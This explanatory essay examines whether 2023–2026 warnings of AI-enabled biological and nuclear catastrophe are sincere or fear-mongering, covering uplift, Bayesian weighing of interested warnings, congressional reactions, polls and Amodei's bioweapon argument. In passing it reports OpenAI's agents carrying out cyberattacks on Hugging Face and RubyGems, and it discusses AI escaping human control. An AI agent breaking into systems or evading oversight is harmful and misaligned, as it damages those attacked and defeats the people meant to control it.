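# Are warnings of AI-enabled nuclear and biological catastrophe genuine or fear-mongering?

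## What is being warned about, and what would make it fear-mongering

Executives of the largest AI companies and members of the United States Congress have warned that AI could help cause a biological, chemical or nuclear catastrophe. Critics, including President Donald Trump, some investors and some security researchers, say the warnings exaggerate a remote danger or serve the interests of the companies that issue them. The dispute bears on legislation. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes Senate negotiations over a bill that would require AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm from their tools.

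The phrase "nuclear and biological catastrophe" runs together three dangers that have different causes and, for the most part, different people warning of them.

### Three separate dangers

AI company leaders warn mostly that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon. Reporters for Axios' news column *Behind the Curtain* asked AI leaders in private what worried them most, and wrote that nearly all of them named a deadly pathogen. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta have said much the same in a joint public letter calling for more safeguards. In the scenario they fear, an attacker uses a model to help design a pathogen, has it synthesised with increasingly cheap tools and releases it, and the disease spreads widely before health authorities recognise it. Axios called this plausible but not likely. The same warnings also cover chemical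 weapons, but a poison does not spread from person to person, so the amount an attacker can make and deliver limits the harm.

AI might also help a person or a state build a nuclear bomb. Few people warn of this by itself. They usually include it in warnings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which AI companies' safety policies and some statutes treat as one category. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and advice from AI cannot replace the industrial plant that produces them.

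Legislators and arms-control specialists worry more about AI inside nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures by which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. A government could create this danger by its own choice, without any terrorist being involved. In 2023 a senator and three representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill to require human control over any launch, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023). Pentagon policy already called for a human "in the loop", Common Dreams noted, and the bill would have made that policy law. A 2026 bill would likewise forbid the Defense Department to use AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Its rationale, according to the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), is that some command decisions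 should stay with people however good the machine is. One can hold that position without predicting that a machine will start a war. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, concluded in 2025 that safeguards in command and control systems currently prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch. They added, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), that this could change if states bring AI models into the decision-making chain or if models gain unauthorised access.

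Evidence about one of these dangers has little bearing on the others. If volunteers with a chatbot fail to grow a virus, for example, that doesn't show whether a military will put a model into its early-warning system. The suspicion that warnings are self-interested is also more plausible for some dangers than for others. Rules on what a model may tell its users apply to AI companies and their competitors, while a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons binds the Pentagon and barely affects a chatbot company.

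Some well-known warnings belong to none of the three. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, the head of xAI, recently pointed back to a 2014 post in which he said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk was comparing the dangers of the two, not predicting a nuclear war. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, feared that AI systems would escape human control and kill everyone. An AI system could use an engineered disease to do this, but the AI itself would be the attacker, whereas in RAND's bioweapon scenario people oversee and carry out the attack.

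### Terms the argument depends on

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with AI than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. Suppose people with textbooks and a search engine complete three of the ten steps in a task, and similar people who also have an AI model complete three as well. The uplift is zero, even if the model answered every question correctly. Novice uplift, for people without laboratory training, would let more people attempt an attack. Expert uplift, for trained biologists, concerns far fewer people but could increase the harm each can do.

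Dual-use research can serve medicine or science, but also weapons. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal on making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. ABC News noted that such work could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. A refusal may therefore stop a weapon or a vaccine, and it is often unclear from the wording of the request which it would be.

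Refusals also work only while the developer controls the model. A company that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run or alter them without the developer's supervision, so the developer cannot apply those measures to private users. Still, Axios observed that the leading companies are more likely to have the computing power to create something new.

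Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry or its largest firms shape regulation to their own advantage. Critics suspect it when leading AI companies ask for rules, because obligations that a large firm can manage may put a small one out of business.

### What the charge of fear-mongering asserts

People who call a warning fear-mongering may mean that it exaggerates the danger, that the person giving the warning does not believe it, or that this person gains from it. They often mean all three, but any one of these can be true while the others are false.

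Whether a warning is exaggerated depends on the facts, and this can be tested only if the warning is specific enough to be wrong. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios cited, 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. They defined a catastrophe as anything that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and help with chemical or biological weapons was only part of the dangerous capabilities category. A newspaper that reported this as a 12% chance of an engineered pandemic would be exaggerating even if the researchers were not. If no catastrophe happened by 2030, that would not prove the researchers wrong, because their estimate implies an 88% chance of that outcome.

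A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it. Coxon, quoted by Rozen, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had just left the company, and his statement is evidence that his former colleagues are sincere, though they could still be mistaken. Their conduct can be held against them, since they keep building what they warn about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a similar example, in which a neighbour who never exercises recommends exercise, and the advice may still be good. The inconsistency is a reason to ask the neighbour for an explanation, but it is weak evidence about exercise.

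Gain is the easiest of the three to establish. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the reporter Garance Burke pointed to the money that AI companies and their investors stand to make from stock-market listings, and to the companies' political aims before the midterm elections. But the sceptics have interests too. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, is a venture capitalist, and investors can lose money from one.

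Prominent critics do not all assert the same things:

- Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype around existential risk is out of proportion to its likelihood. That is a claim of exaggeration, with no accusation of bad faith.
- Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI risk council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and said that they help the companies to recruit. He asserts exaggeration and gain, and the companies could still be sincere.
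- Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of unproven threats draws attention from harms that AI already does, to Silicon Valley's comfort. Her complaint is mostly about gain and priorities.
- Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, which asserts falsehood and deceit and names a different beneficiary.

All four were discussing AI's threat to humanity in general. Their objections only partly apply to biological weapons, because an attack by people using AI does not require the AI to escape human control.

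Cases outside AI show that the three claims can be true together or separately. Scareware, software that displays false virus alerts to sell a cure, is fear-mongering in the full sense because the danger is invented, the seller knows it, and the seller profits. In 1976 American health officials found swine influenza at an army base, warned of a pandemic and had more than 40 million people vaccinated. The pandemic never came, but there is little reason to doubt that the officials believed their warning. Years before Bernard Madoff's investment business collapsed in 2008, an analyst who worked for a competing firm, and so had an interest in the matter, correctly told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the business was a fraud.

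A fourth combination, a sincere warning that overstates the danger, is harder to spot from outside. A surgeon who recommends too many operations may believe each one is necessary. Similarly, someone can overrate a danger without lying if they have built a career on it, their colleagues share their view, and their company's value rises with the perceived power of its product.

### What a motive does to a warning

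Dismissing a claim because of the speaker's interests is what logic textbooks call a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that pollution from their factories is within legal limits. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies may still be sound.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher David Hitchcock agrees that bias doesn't prove error, but he thinks people who point out bias seldom claim that it does. He asked a climate scientist about a slide which said that almost all critics of climate predictions were backed by people with much to lose. The scientist confirmed that he meant it as advice to scrutinise the critics' arguments carefully, which Hitchcock considers fair. Pointing out bias can be overdone, though. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*,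 Yap argues that unconscious bias can make an irrelevant personal attack seem effective even to someone who recognises that it is irrelevant.

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, shows how large the discount ought to be. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use it to combine what a speaker says with how reliable the speaker is. Applied to a warning, it reads:

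P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) ÷ [P(warning | real) × P(real) + P(warning | not real) × P(not real)]

P(real) is the prior, the probability one gives the danger before hearing the warning. How much the warning should change it depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the warning if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not real. The numbers here are illustrative and are not estimates about AI. With a prior of 10%, the danger would be real in 100 of 1,000 such cases.

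| Kind of speaker | Chance of warning if real | Chance of warning if not real | True warnings | False warnings | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns mainly on evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Would probably warn anyway | 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 540 | about 14% |
| Warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 810 | 10% |

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A warning that is nine times as likely if the danger is real raises that to 50%. If the speaker would probably have warned anyway, the warning raises it only to about 14%, and if the speaker would have warned regardless, it stays at 10%. None of these warnings lowers the reader's belief. A warning would do that only if the speaker were more likely to give it when the danger was absent, and a financial motive alone does not produce that.

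The false-alarm rate of 0.6 can come from doubt about the speaker. Suppose a listener sees a 37.5% chance that a company warns mainly on evidence, as in the top row, and a 62.5% chance that it warns regardless. Weighting the two false-alarm rates by these chances gives 0.6. On hearing the warning, the listener should lower the chance that the company warns mainly on evidence to about 11%, but still raise belief in the danger to 14%. McGrew (2025) makes the general point in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* that a witness to something improbable can lose credibility and yet substantially confirm it.

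Repeating a warning adds very little evidence. A company that has warned once will probably warn again whether or not the danger is real, so its tenth warning has a likelihood ratio close to one. Extra signatures on a joint letter have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Five independent speakers who would probably warn anyway would together raise belief in the danger from 10% to about 46%. But executives who share a market, investors and a motive are not independent, and the more similar their reasons for signing, the closer the figure stays to the 14% that one such speaker would justify.

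After a warning from an interested party, the probability that the danger is real stands at 14%. Evidence from other sources can change it much more than the warning did. A laboratory trial, or an assessment by scientists whom no AI company pays, would raise it to 60% if the result were nine times as likely with a real danger as without one. An equally strong result in the other direction would lower it from 14% to about 2%.

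## How the dispute has run in public, 2023 to 2026

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, more than 300 people signed it. They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists whose research underlies modern AI.

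The signatories proposed no policy, which made the statement easier to sign. In March Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others had asked for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Hinton had declined to join them because he thought Chinese developers would continue anyway, but he signed the May statement. The signatories also did not explain how AI would cause extinction. They mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only for comparison, though a hurried reader could think they meant that AI would cause them.

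Critics answered within hours. Some experts told reporters that discussing extinction was counterproductive while AI was already spreading misinformation and biased results. Others accused executives like Altman of raising the subject to distract people from those problems.

By October 2025 critics were making a different accusation. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" hurting start-ups. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had written an essay about his own fear of the systems AI companies were building.

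The critics of 2023 suspected companies of talking about extinction to escape regulation, whereas Sacks suspected one company of doing so to bring regulation about. A company could do both by steering legislators away from rules on present harms and towards rules it can easily meet on distant dangers. The accusers usually want opposite things, though; the first group wants more regulation of what AI does now, while Sacks wanted less regulation by the states.

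### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X, accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he had worked there for four months and gave up his equity when he left. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that the post had more than 110 million views.

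The warning became much harder to dismiss as one former employee's opinion when Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger leads the company's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Many readers took his post for a blunder or for marketing before the company's stock-market listing. Axios pointed out that prominent people in AI had said similar things for years. Hinton had given a 10% to 20% chance of extinction and Musk a risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

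By the end of that week dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. None of these proposals singled out biological or nuclear weapons. But the senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

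On Saturday Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Altman publicly agreed the same weekend. Musk also endorsed the essay, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

Trump replied on Monday, September 14, writing that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, also quotes his view that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it. That day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a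 technology conference, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that there was too much alarmism.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, connected with the election season and growing competition from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). The older estimates from Hinton and Musk count against the idea that anyone invented the alarm for the 2026 elections, though they don't rule out that someone chose a useful moment to publicise it.

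### A divided Republican party

Several Republicans thought the companies were after money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking", seeking profit through government favours instead of better products. In interviews for Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Rick Scott said that businesses that asked him for regulation when he was governor of Florida wanted to avoid competition, and Senator Ted Budd wondered whether AI companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

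*Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) quotes Representative Troy Downing, a former research scientist, complaining of "a false sense of urgency". He said that any executive "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, so something else must be going on. His challenge is fair, but if one company stopped alone, its rivals would continue, and Amodei had asked the leading companies to slow down together.

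More than a dozen other Republicans disagreed with the president and told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", which is a judgement more about voters than about AI. They are a small part of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and MS NOW's count covers only those who spoke to its reporters. Still, Republicans seldom contradict Trump on the record in such numbers.

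People could take the danger seriously without supporting new rules. Representative Ralph Norman told MS NOW that he did not see the concerns as a hoax. But when reporters asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, he said the subject was too complex. Budd, despite his suspicion, wanted the companies to put their engineering effort into safety.

Trump's defenders interpreted his words more narrowly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the hoax Trump meant was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. He also remarked that the alarm had come 49 days before an election. Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House AI task force, thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, and himself urged Congress to act before "a Chernobyl moment". Both interpretations are easier to defend than what Trump wrote, which covered "all other things bad".

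Little legislation followed. House Democrats met privately, Sanders arranged an expert briefing for senators, and the House adjourned until after the midterm elections. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

The argument resumed at the end of the month, when an interviewer on NBC's *Meet the Press* asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, whether AI could wipe out humanity, and Gates said that it could lead to "a billion deaths". Fox News then asked senators about the remark for *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026). John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called it "incredibly irresponsible" and accused Gates of "fearmongering". He worried that a frightened public would demand rules that favoured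 a handful of leading companies. Angus King, an independent from Maine, said that Gates's warning was less dire than the 10% chance of extinction that some people in AI had given, and that the matter was very serious. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was more worried about Republican leaders sending Congress home without acting on AI.

None of the three discussed how AI might kill a billion people or how likely that was. Cornyn's fear about regulation could come true even if Gates were sincere and right. King compared a number of deaths with a probability. In a world of about eight billion people, a 10% chance that everyone dies means 800 million expected deaths. A catastrophe that killed one billion would have to be 80% likely to match that, and Gates had said only that it could happen.

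### Nuclear war, doomers, hoaxes and panic

When the signatories of the 2023 statement named nuclear war, they compared AI to one of the threats people already fear most. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults could each choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war while 26% chose a pandemic. The analogy is weak as evidence because two nuclear bombs had destroyed cities before governments began to negotiate over such weapons, whereas extinction by AI is a forecast. Obernolte's comparison with Chernobyl has different implications because Chernobyl was an accident at a power station, and the usual remedy for that is safety regulation of the industry, not an arms treaty.

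Critics call people who give these warnings "doomers," whether they are certain of extinction or put the chance at one in ten and expect things to turn out well. Sacks has gone further and described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. The phrase draws attention to who pays for the warnings.

Trump used the word "hoax", but a forecast of 10% could be far too high and still be sincere. He also listed AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments, subjects on which his supporters already had a view. Opinion had begun to divide politically anyway. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026 the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was almost unchanged among conservatives,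 at 44%.

Journalists preferred "panic", which describes the audience's reaction and leaves open whether the danger is real. Solender's headline includes the word, but he reported that congressional leaders showed little urgency and that the House had only four working days left before the election. Critics on the left also used it. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* in the liberal magazine The American Prospect, called mass panic the worst setting for sound policy and argued for using existing laws. They saw Amodei's proposal that the biggest AI companies coordinate a slowdown as a step towards a cartel.

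That is close to the charge of regulatory capture that Cruz and Cornyn made from the right. By October reporters were presenting the companies' motives as a choice. Hallas (2026), in the headline of *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, asked whether the companies wanted "protection or profit", though they might want both. She also reported critics' concern that the safety campaign would sideline American companies that favour open-source models.

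Trump's own argument conflicts with this charge if both are applied to the same rules. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to criticise their business sense, but if he is right about what the rules would do, the executives are asking for something that would hurt them, which is a reason to think they believe what they say. Cruz's suspicion holds only if the rules would leave the largest companies better off.

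### Two dangers under one headline

Most of the quarrel in September was about AI escaping human control, whereas the warnings about biological weapons are mainly about people misusing AI. Axios explained that people use "doom" as a catch-all for both, and much of the coverage did not distinguish between them.

In a single paragraph, Wimbish and Dayen listed the events that had deepened the frenzy after Coxon's post, including Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, Anthropic's announcement that it had stopped several scientists' efforts that could have led to biological weapons, and a report that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Hubinger's estimate is an expert's opinion about loss of control. The requests Anthropic stopped are evidence that people seek AI's help with dangerous biology. The attack on RubyGems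 is evidence that AI agents can break into computer systems, but it has little bearing on whether an untrained person could grow a virus with a chatbot's advice.

When these events appear together, a reader may take the cyberattacks as evidence that the bioweapon warnings are right too. A reader who finds the idea of robots taking over ridiculous may also dismiss the bioweapon warnings along with it. Trump's "all other things bad" invites that kind of dismissal. Tillis, arguing against him, told doubters to look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen, but did not say which danger he meant. Senator John Kennedy was more specific, describing "the Terminator risk", by which he meant AI systems that become something like an independent species and stop working for people.

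The two dangers have a common cause. A more capable model may give better advice on biology and may also be harder to supervise, so rapid improvement in AI is some evidence for both. That evidence is indirect, because a company might prevent nearly all misuse of its model and still lose control of it, or keep full control of a model that gives its users dangerous advice.

### What the public believes

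Three polls from 2026 asked Americans about AI and human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll that the magazine The Argument conducted before the events of September. Landymore reported the second poll, by Politico. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Source | Respondents | What the pollsters asked | Result |
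|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 3,008 registered voters, May 29 to June 3 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Landymore | More than 2,000 adults, September | How great the chance is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds at least "moderate", including 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults, results released September 30 | How concerned they are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very and 35% somewhat concerned; 25% not so concerned or not at all |

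The results range from 27% to 73%, and much of the difference probably comes from the wording. A person who thinks extinction has a 5% chance would not call it likely but might reasonably be very concerned. The September warnings may also have raised the two later figures. These questions were about the survival of humanity, so the answers don't measure how many people expect an engineered pandemic or a nuclear launch.

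Journalists drew opposite conclusions about the public's mood. Landymore's headline describes most Americans as "terrified". Jain emphasised that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and that a quarter thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Those voters might still care about AI but worry more about next month's rent. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to calm people. In another survey by YouGov, 63% of those who use AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never use them.

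Only 26% of respondents in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. But in a Quinnipiac University poll of Americans, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival. Those figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have been both concerned and distrustful.

Respondents also distinguished between dangers that headlines combine. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

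The public is less divided on AI policy than Congress. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured an outright pause, as did 44% of Trump's voters. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken in late February and early March, found that they trusted neither party to deal with AI (Washington Times, 2026).

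## The case that the warnings are sincere and the danger real

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, warned a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI could help people make biological weapons. His company, Anthropic, had spent about six months studying the danger with biosecurity specialists. He told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon required expert knowledge that people couldn't find on Google or in a textbook, and that AI models could already supply part of it, though unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models would supply the rest, enabling many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

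### Skill and motive

Mass killing takes both ability and desire. Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that few people have both. He starts from a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy published some 25 years earlier. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, whereas genetics would put great destructive power within reach of small groups.

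Amodei thinks the difficulty of the biology has protected everyone so far. A person who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable and disciplined character, and a career to lose, and such people seldom want to kill strangers at random. People who do want to are more often unstable, and few of them could get through years of training. There are exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, but Amodei regards them as rare.

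AI could remove this protection by giving the skill to people who already have the motive. Amodei mainly fears a model that guides an average person through the whole process over weeks or months and works out what went wrong at each failure, much as technical support helps a customer with a broken computer. He is less worried about a model revealing a single fact, since anyone can already download the genomes of many viruses.

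Evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated seems to contradict him. He replies that difficult attacks filter out the unskilled, so the people who succeed at them will be capable even if most people with the motive are not. This explains the difficult attacks, but not why educated people also commit stabbings and shootings, which almost anyone can carry out. His better evidence is that crimes needing little skill, such as school shootings, do attract people who have little.

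### How a few more able people could multiply the risk

Invented numbers can show how much the argument depends on motive. Suppose 50,000 people could make a contagious weapon, and each has a one-in-five-million chance of trying in a given year. AI then gives 5,000 more people the same ability, an increase of 10%. Multiplying the number of people by each person's chance of trying gives the expected number of attempts a year, *a*. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−10*a*).

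| Who is able | Yearly chance that each newcomer tries | Expected attempts a year | Chance of an attempt within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 experts | no newcomers | 0.010 | 9.5% |
| Experts and 5,000 newcomers with the experts' motives | 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.011 | 10.4% |
| Experts and 5,000 newcomers who are 100 times as likely to try | 1 in 50,000 | 0.110 | 66.7% |

If AI increased the number of people able to make such a weapon by 10%, and the newcomers were as likely to try as the experts, attempts would also rise by 10%. If the newcomers were a hundred times as likely to try, there would be eleven times as many attempts. A large difference is plausible because the newcomers would select themselves, and few people would spend months asking a model how to make a weapon just because they were curious. But the eleven-fold result depends on the hundredfold figure, which is an assumption.

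Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon may not want to. A germ may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Most of them may also lack the patience for months of laboratory work. He adds that murderers tend to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no new technology to explain the change. If such factors made the newcomers only ten times as likely to try as the experts, attempts would double instead of rising elevenfold.

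Amodei answers that motives can change, that organised terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will prepare for a long time, and that the wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". One attack could be enough for a catastrophe, but how often the motive arises still matters, because a danger that comes once in ten years calls for different measures from one that comes once in a thousand. Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible. He expects the risk to build up across millions of people over a few years, with deaths possibly in the millions.

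He raises the best argument against his own position, which is some evidence that he is sincere. He also writes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that people sceptical of the risks may be right. Someone who only wanted to frighten readers would have less reason to include either of these concessions.

### Is knowledge what stops attackers?

The example assumes that newcomers advised by AI succeed as often as experts. Critics doubt this because much laboratory skill comes from practice. Suppose that one in ten expert attempts succeeds, but only one in a thousand newcomer attempts does. Attempts would still rise elevenfold, but successful attacks would rise by only 10%.

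The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo complicates both sides' arguments. The cult had a motive for a biological attack, and a senior member who had trained in virology at Kyoto University tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but failed. Amodei takes this as a sign of how high the barrier to making such weapons was in 1995, and says it is now substantially lower. But the failure also shows that a scientific education does not guarantee success, so an AI model that provided only the equivalent of that education might not enable someone to make a weapon.

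He can reply that his imagined model does more than a textbook. A novice who can describe a failed experiment and get a correct diagnosis may need less practice than one working from written instructions. Laboratory trials are needed to measure how far this makes up for inexperience. He also expects AI to help trained people, who already have the practical skill. If AI tripled the success rate of the 50,000 experts in the example, the number of successful attacks would triple even with no newcomers.

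Amodei's most extreme case also depends on experts. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Natural enzymes might be unable to break down such organisms, which in the worst case could crowd out other life. In their report, the scientists estimated that mirror bacteria were one to a few decades away. Amodei suggests that AI far more capable than the models of January 2026 could shorten that time, but he acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could create mirror life and what it would do.

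### The 2023 forecast and the claims of 2026

The two to three years in Amodei's testimony ended between July 2025 and July 2026, so his later statements allow a rough check.

| Date | What Amodei said about AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Models supply some of the missing knowledge, unreliably. There is a substantial risk that they will supply all of it in two to three years |
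| Mid-2025, as he described it later | Anthropic's measurements suggest that models may double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas |
| January 2026 | Without safeguards, models are probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a technical degree outside biology through the whole process |
| June 2026 | Biological risks "may soon follow" the risks that AI already poses to cybersecurity |

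By his own account, AI moved in the direction he forecast, but towards the slow end of his range. In January models were "approaching" the level he had described, and in June, a month before the forecast period ended, he still placed the biological danger in the near future. The lack of an attack counts only slightly against him, because he had forecast what models would be able to do, and companies had meanwhile added safeguards.

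The mid-2025 figures are Anthropic's own, and a ratio can make a risk sound greater than it is. Without the starting figure, a reader can't tell how dangerous the models had become, because tripling a 1% chance of success gives 3%, while tripling a 20% chance gives 60%.

Amodei complains that sceptics have changed their objection. In 2023 they said that Google already offered everything a model could. Later they said that models gave theoretical information but couldn't help anyone obtain a weapon. He says the first objection was wrong because certain key steps and much practical know-how were never on Google, and by the end of 2023 models were adding information on some steps. But a person could reasonably give up the first objection and keep the second, because knowing about a weapon is different from being able to make one.

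The policies Amodei wants have changed more than his argument has. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explains that in 2023 and 2024 he feared early laws would impose useless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. By June 2026 he thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted binding rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for danger in four areas, including biological weapons, and the government could block a model's release.

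His main evidence for the change came from cybersecurity, where Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. This supports the general point that dangerous abilities can arrive before the rules for them. It is weaker evidence about biology, because a hacker can test an attack on a computer in seconds, while someone growing a virus has to wait for the experiment.

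In September, Amodei went further and called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay lists bioterrorism among the serious risks and argues that capabilities should grow slowly enough for prevention to keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei writes that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

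That is reasonable, but it makes the warning harder for outsiders to check. A year without an attack could mean that the safeguards worked or that there was little danger to begin with. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by testing models with their safeguards switched off, the condition Amodei attached to his claim in January.

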